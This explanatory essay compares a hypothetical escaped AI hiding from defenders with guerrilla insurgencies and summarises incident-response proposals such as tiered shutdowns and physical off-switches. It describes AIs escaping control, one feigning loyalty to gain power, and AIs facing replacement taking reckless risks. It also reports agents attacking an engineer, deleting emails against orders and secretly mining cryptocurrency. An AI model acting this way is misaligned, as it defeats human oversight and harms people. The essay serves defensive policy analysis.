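According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length grows about elevenfold in two years. If a hidden AI improved half as fast, after two years it could do tasks about three times as long as when it escaped, but the newest models could do tasks about three times as long as the hidden AI could. It would be more dangerous to anyone with old, badly protected computers, but further from being able to rule.

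The gap could widen faster than this. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as AI systems help build their successors. He wants companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up. If they did, an AI that had already escaped would not fall as far behind, although escapes might also become less likely.

A hidden AI could try to keep up by downloading a newer open model and switching to it. Because the new model would have its own weights, it might not share the old one's aims. The hidden AI would need a reliable way to give another model the aims it intended, which its own developers had failed to find.

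Falling behind could also make an AI reckless. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. An AI that expects a better model within months may have its best chance at the start, so it has less reason to wait than a guerrilla movement that expects to grow stronger.

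### Where the comparison with insurgents fails

Insurgents scatter because they are weaker than the government, so their record is little guide to how an AI stronger than its opponents would behave. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that AI is likely to surpass people by a wide margin in every ability, including military ones. It cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. If an AI made a similar leap, counts of past guerrilla wars would not help predict what happened next.

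The comparison with Go favors the rogue AI, though, because both Go players start with an empty board and as many stones as they need. A rogue AI would start with far fewer computer chips than its opponents, who would also have AI systems of their own. Great skill could make up for some of that disadvantage, but nobody knows how much.

An AI might also gain power without fighting. Sinn Féin and Gustavo Petro won office in elections after their movements had stopped fighting. In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, the hidden AI's main competitor is an AI that pretends to be loyal and makes a deal with the head of a big AI firm to help each other gain unlimited power. Such an AI would have to hide its aims but not its existence, so it could train openly on the best chips. People could also lose control without a hostile AI, if they came to depend on AI too heavily to do without it. We can learn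 little about either danger from the history of sieges and guerrillas.

Finally, no case of a rogue AI exists to check the comparison against. Krueger (2026) disagrees in *Rogue AI is already here*, though mostly about what "rogue" means, and cites three incidents from early 2026. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails after being told to stop, and a third secretly mined cryptocurrency. These agents acted against people's wishes, but none is known to have stayed beyond its operator's control. That is why Sourbut could still call full escape hypothetical in October, after much more serious incidents.

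### When control is extremely costly or impossible to regain

Gruetzemacher divides the most serious incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan, while the second can only be prevented. He recommends automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge, for accidents such as AI systems setting one another off faster than people can follow. If an AI deliberately resists control, he would instead step up the response in stages.

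He sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how firmly they have established themselves.

| | Not yet established | Widely established |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest ability** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple copies on cloud servers and household devices, hard to remove completely |
| **High ability** | A new escapee that still depends on computers people can identify | A power-seeking AI that has prepared for attempts to stop it |

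The swarm resembles the guerrilla movements that survived in hiding for decades without winning much. The newly escaped AI resembles Castro's band in the days after it landed in Cuba, when Batista's army had its best chance to destroy it and nearly did.

The response also has three levels. At Class 0, people isolate the AI with measures limited to one data centre. At Class 1, they shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network or disable robots. At Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could cut billions of people off from medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a level when the incident's damage exceeds roughly what the next level would cause.

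That rule has a weakness if officials count only the damage already done. A hidden AI might do no damage while it gathered resources, so it would cross the threshold only after it had established itself. Counting expected damage would help. If there were a 1 percent chance that an escaped AI would cause $5 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $50 billion, and a shutdown costing $10 billion would be worth it even before the AI had done any damage. But nobody can estimate that probability with confidence, and each false alarm would make the next shutdown harder to justify.

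He proposes safeguards that software cannot override, to keep incidents reversible. Robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission, and power stations could have physical off-switches. Stocks of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one. He thinks this would also deter an AI from trying to take control. It might, but deterrence works poorly on an opponent with nothing to lose, and an AI about to be replaced could be in that position.

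### What follows for defenders

Insurgents without a state sponsor have a poor record, which gives defenders a reason to deny a rogue AI sponsors and sanctuary, even if the record partly reflects sponsors' tendency to pick likely winners. A sponsor could be a government or a rich person hoping to use the AI against rivals. A sanctuary could be a country that refuses to cooperate, or a cloud company that does not verify its customers' identities. Such checks can work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, although models have improved since February. If an AI spread across several countries, no single government could reach all of it unless the others cooperated or that government was willing to violate their sovereignty.

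Defenders also have the best chance early, before the AI has money, accounts and spare copies, but they have to notice it first. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Companies quickly confined their agents more tightly after the summer's incidents, but according to Verma they cannot contain an AI they have not detected. Officials can most easily risk acting on a false alarm when the measures cause little disruption, such as cancelling passwords or isolating one data centre.

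The Islamic State still had fighters in Iraq and Syria years after it lost its last territory there. Similarly, even after a successful response, a rogue AI could have dormant copies that start again when people relax their controls. Gruetzemacher therefore wants defenders to remove the threat before they lift the emergency measures. One proposal is to build AI systems that hunt the rogue one, but these systems might need to be as free of restrictions as their target. Replacing the affected computers and networks would be much more certain to work, but he doubts that anyone would pay for that unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.
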